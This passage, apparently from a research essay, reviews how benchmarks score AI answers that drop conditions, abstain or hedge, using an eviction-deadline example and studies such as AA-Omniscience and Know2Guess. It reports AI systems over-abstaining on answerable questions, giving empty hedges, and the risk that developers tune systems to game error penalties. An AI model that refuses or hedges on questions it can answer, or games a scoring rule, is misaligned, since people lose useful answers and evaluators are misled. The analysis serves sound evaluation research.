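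Kalai and colleagues recognise the gap. In 2025 they said they wanted a system to give the most useful response in which it has at least t confidence, and this could well be a narrower response. But they note that their definition of an error doesn't cover questions whose answer depends on facts missing from the prompt, and in 2026 they call the three categories deliberately simple.

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares six alternative scoring methods from educational testing on 31 models, using multiple-choice questions. One, confidence-based marking, asks for an answer and a confidence level. At the highest level, a correct answer earns 3 points and an error loses 6. If a system assigns 92% probability to "yes", its expected score at that level is 3 × 0.92 − 6 × 0.08 = 2.28 points, compared with 1.68 at the middle level and 0.92 at the lowest. The system therefore does best by giving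 a flat "yes" at the highest confidence level.

Elimination scoring comes closer to rewarding a narrower answer. The system rules out options and earns credit for the share of wrong ones it eliminates, but it scores 0 if it eliminates the right one. Suppose a question about an appeal deadline offers 14, 30, 60 and 90 days. A system that correctly narrows the answer to 30 or 60 can eliminate the other two and earn 0.67. However, it can earn this without stating that the deadline depends on whether the government is a party.

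Confidence-based marking and ordinary negative marking ranked the models much as accuracy did, while elimination scoring and Brier-scored probabilities changed the ranking more. This suggests that a penalty for errors may add little new information about multiple-choice performance. The result is weaker evidence about open questions, where a system can qualify its answer in its own words.

*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (Burns, 2025) makes the related criticism that a penalty on one final answer doesn't distinguish a system whose remaining belief leans towards other wrong answers from one that leans towards "I don't know". Burns proposes a score that does. But on the eviction question, a system could spread its belief sensibly and still not know which four states are the exceptions.

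### Which benchmarks now penalise errors

The clearest example is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a set of 6,000 questions in fields including law, health and software. It scores a correct answer +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, then scales the total to run from −100 to 100. Only three of the 36 models tested in the paper scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. The real improvement is probably larger, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy.

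These results show that newer models are much better at recognising what they don't know, but not that they are better at handling partial truths. Jackson and colleagues built the questions to have a single answer and had an automated agent revise or remove ambiguous ones. For instance, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. An accurate answer at the wrong level of detail scores 0, and so does a response that says it needs more context, such as "Which state?"

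The size of the penalty for wrong answers can decide which model looks better, so a builder who fixes one penalty is in effect choosing between rankings. From Jackson and colleagues' figures, GPT-5 at its high setting was right on 39% of questions and wrong on about 49%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku was right on 16% and wrong on about 22%. GPT-5 was far ahead on accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 it scored about −10, behind Haiku at about −6. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) re-scored published results in this way and found that such a pair swaps rank at a penalty of 0.834.

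*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a larger penalty of 4, so answering raises the expected score only above 80% confidence. It tests commercial products that look up documents before they answer, and it doesn't tell the vendors about the penalty, so it measures how a product behaves as sold. Kalai and colleagues state their penalties to the model, which tests whether it can adapt to the stakes, but they concede that real users rarely mention a confidence threshold. The product's normal behaviour matters more to a tenant.

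Some rubric benchmarks now also let errors push a score below zero. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), on Saudi dialect and culture, does this because a response that gives a wrong answer and adds fabrications is misleading as well as unhelpful. *MA-Bench* (2026), on operational planning, lists specific wrong moves and deducts points for each according to its severity. It does not stop the score at zero, because that would hide the behaviour the deductions are meant to catch. Thirteen of these negative criteria had to be corrected because their marking was reversed, which is an easy mistake because a response "passes" a negative criterion by making the wrong move.

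Artificial Analysis has also made its implementation of Harvey's legal benchmark stricter. Version 1.1 gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every criterion. But the check compares the work with the source documents to find false content, so it might not catch a contract memo that states a clause accurately but omits the exception on the next page. A list of wrong moves, as in *MA-Bench*, could include that omission if the builder thought of it.

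### Evidence that systems drop conditions

Scoring rules like these matter mainly if systems often leave out conditions. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a small study, gives the most direct evidence that they do. Mohammadi wrote three-part questions, mostly about UK immigration and university admissions, and gave two small models reference material that covered only some of the parts. Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material cut these rates to 0% and 6%.

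The errors that remained were mostly answers that overstated the material:

| Reference material | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Many job sites prohibit bots | "No" |
| A lawful basis is needed, such as consent or a contract | Explicit consent is needed |
| Most programmes require a score of 6.5 | The score needed is 6.5 |

In each case, the model was given the qualification but left it out, so a better search tool wouldn't have fixed the problem. Mohammadi notes that the models often did this by reducing the material to a "yes" or "no". A benchmark requires the same simplification when its prompts allow only those two words, as Housing Statute QA's suggested prompts do.

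The measured rate of added or strengthened claims depends on the judge. On parts that the material covered, Haiku as the judge found such claims in 2% of Haiku's answers and 8% of Llama's. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% and 19%. One person wrote all 30 cases, and Haiku and Llama are much weaker than today's best models, so these rates don't show how often a leading model drops a condition.

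In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded the answers that three legal AI products, ChatGPT and a group of practising lawyers gave to about 200 US legal research questions. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. The lawyers and all three legal AI products did markedly worse on these questions, but ChatGPT did not.

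This is limited evidence of oversimplification, because accuracy made up only half of the score and citing good authorities made up another 40%. On the one question that asked for a survey of all 50 states, ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct and complete answers but lost points for citing too few sources. One product relied on a secondary source, and another timed out. Vals AI also told the products which jurisdictions to search, so the study didn't test whether they would notice a missing jurisdiction. It collected the answers in July 2025, so the results are old for AI products.

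Accuracy can also vary by location when a question concerns just one place. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite research by Curran and colleagues that found hallucination rates for legal questions differed by place. An average over all places could hide this variation, much as 0.92 hides a complete failure in four states.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, conclude that systems are more likely to misread or over-generalise a relevant passage than to invent something from an irrelevant one. They tested eight systems on 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the GDPR questions, the claims divided as follows:

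| Support for the system's claims | Share |
|---|---|
| Reference answer | 49.6% |
| Relevant passage only | 47.5% |
| Irrelevant passage only | 1.4% |
| None | 1.5% |

The scoring tool counts only the claims in the first row as correct. The text of the law supports the claims in the second row, which may be marked wrong only because the reference answer omits them. Some of these claims could be over-generalisations, while others could be valid details, including exceptions. If the reference answer gave only a default rule, a system that added the exception would lose precision. The 47.5% is therefore poor evidence that systems oversimplify. It is a good reason to put exceptions in reference answers, so that systems are not penalised for stating them.

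### Graders who miss the difference

A penalty for dropping a condition works only if the grader detects the omission. Mohammadi tested a model judge by labelling three samples of 30 question parts without seeing its verdicts. In the first round, which assessed whether the system had answered each part and whether the material supported the answer, Mohammadi and the judge agreed on 28 of 30 parts (kappa 0.89). Both disagreements involved answers with an extra claim, so Mohammadi created a separate verdict for those. Agreement fell to 18 of 30 in the second round (kappa 0.45). After the rules were clarified, kappa was 0.52 with Haiku as the judge and 0.61 with Sonnet.

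Not all the disagreements were about strengthened wording. Five of the 12 in the second round were Mohammadi's own errors, mostly about refusals. In the third round, the Haiku judge disagreed with Mohammadi on ten parts. When he reread them, Mohammadi found that the judge had missed three strengthened answers and that he himself had wrongly flagged three close paraphrases. The judge was also right about two others, including one with a dropped "most", and the last two were borderline. With 30 parts per round, the kappas are imprecise. Still, both people and models seem much better at judging whether a question has an answer than whether the answer is slightly too strong.

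The choice of judge also changed the comparison between models. On the runs without the extra instruction, the Haiku judge scored Haiku as correct on 54% of the parts and Llama on 44%. The Sonnet judge gave them 30% and 32%, too close to separate the two models. Haiku may have favoured its own answers, but Mohammadi thinks most of the gap came from general leniency.

Das and colleagues tested whether RefChecker, an automatic tool, could detect claims that contradict the law. A legal expert had identified seven such claims for the GDPR and 24 for the civil code. RefChecker's F1 was only 4.4% on the first set and 28.1% on the second. Its precision and recall imply that it found one of the seven and eight of the 24, and that most of the claims it flagged were false positives. It ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4, and seven claims are too few for a reliable rate, so a current model might do much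 better. Someone would need to test RefChecker with a current model before relying on it to apply penalties.

The incentive weakens quickly when the grader misses errors. With a penalty of 9 and a perfect grader, the flat "yes" on the eviction question has an expected score of 0.20. If the grader catches only a third of the wrong answers, as RefChecker did for the civil code, and marks the others correct, the expected score rises to 0.73, while "I don't know" still earns 0. A benchmark with a severe penalty could therefore still reward the flat answer because of its grader.

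Grading by preference has other biases. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite evidence that both people and models can favour length and formatting over content quality. They also warn that model judges share the weaknesses of the systems they grade. If a system answers "30 days" because it misses the federal-party exception, a judge that also misses the exception will accept the answer.

### Credit for saying nothing

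Scoring can also fail in the opposite way, by rewarding systems for being vague. A system that abstained on every AA-Omniscience question would have come fourth out of 36 in 2025. Jackson and colleagues point out that no real model came close to abstaining on everything, since even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions. But developers optimise for scores, and a heavy penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining a safe choice.

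One way to detect this is to include both questions a system should answer and questions on which it should abstain, and report errors on each kind separately, as *Know2Guess* (2026) does. Qwen3-8B abstained on every question where it should have, but also on 36% of the questions it should have answered. Qwen3.5-9B abstained on 92% of the questions where it should have and 6% of those it should have answered. A benchmark that counted only correct abstentions would rank Qwen3-8B higher, but Qwen3-8B scored lower on overall reliability (0.47 versus 0.57).

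For partial truths, a needless "it depends" is the equivalent of a needless abstention. The versions of Housing Statute QA's questions that omit the state could test for this, since a system that always asked for the state would lose marks on the 43 questions whose answer doesn't vary by state.

Another kind of empty hedging adds a disclaimer to a flat answer, as in "You have 30 days, but deadlines can vary." Mohammadi's rubric has the useful rule that a hedge doesn't cancel a claim, so the grader would mark "You have 30 days" as if the disclaimer weren't there. A condition such as "unless a federal agency is a party" does change the claim, because it identifies the cases where the deadline differs.

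Graders also need to avoid penalising statements that information is missing. Mohammadi ran a standard automatic measure, RAGAS faithfulness, on 20 responses. None received a perfect score, although he had judged five to be free of unsupported claims. The measure counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement because the reference material doesn't contain that sentence.

### Comparing the remedies

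Four changes to the scoring could reward answers that state conditions without rewarding vague ones. The simplest is to pair items that differ in one fact and give credit only if the system gets both right. For the eviction question, the builder would pair each state that is an exception with a state that follows the rule. Graders would then check only two plain answers, which avoids the difficult judgements about wording. Security researchers already do this with flawed and repaired versions of functions.

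But pairs name the state, so they don't test whether a system mentions the exceptions when a tenant leaves her state out. For questions that omit the state, the builder can give credit only for correctly named exceptions and use F1 to discourage long lists. The table below compares the two remedies with ordinary accuracy. It includes an overcautious system that treats 20 states as exceptions, including the four correct ones.

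| System | Accuracy by state | Pairs right | F1 on named exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Always says "It depends on your state" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows two of the four exceptions | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Treats 20 states as exceptions | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Knows all four exceptions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both remedies give no credit to a flat "yes" or an empty hedge. Scoring by pairs gives too much credit to the overcautious system, which wrongly tells tenants in 16 states that they have a protection they lack. F1 ranks that system below the one that identifies two exceptions, which seems right. Where the law differs in dozens of states, no useful answer could list them all, so the builder should instead give credit for asking where the tenant lives.

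The third remedy is a veto, which sets the score to zero for a dangerous omission, as in Taranukhin and Shwartz's framework. It stops a system from making up for a missed deadline with polite prose, but it also magnifies grading errors. Suppose a judge wrongly finds an unqualified deadline in one of every ten perfect responses. A veto would lower the average score by 10 percentage points, while the 6-point deduction in the 20-point appeal rubric would lower it by 3. Given how often graders disagree about slightly strengthened claims, vetoes are best kept for omissions that the builder has listed in advance and that an expert confirms.

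The fourth approach is to weight errors by the harm they could do. Kalai and colleagues considered this in 2025 and judged it impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. Taranukhin and Shwartz think it can work with three levels of risk, if the evaluation's builders publish the weights in advance and test how much the results depend on them.

The eviction example shows why that test is necessary. The flat "yes" is wrong in four states, where a tenant might give up a home she could have kept. The overcautious system is wrong in 16, where a tenant might spend money fighting an eviction she can't stop. If the first kind of error counts three times as much as the second, the flat "yes" loses 12 points and the overcautious system loses 16. If it counts five times as much, the flat "yes" loses 20 and ranks below the overcautious system. The two tie at a weight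 of four. Few experts could defend four over three or five, so a builder should report the ranking at several weights and say where it changes.
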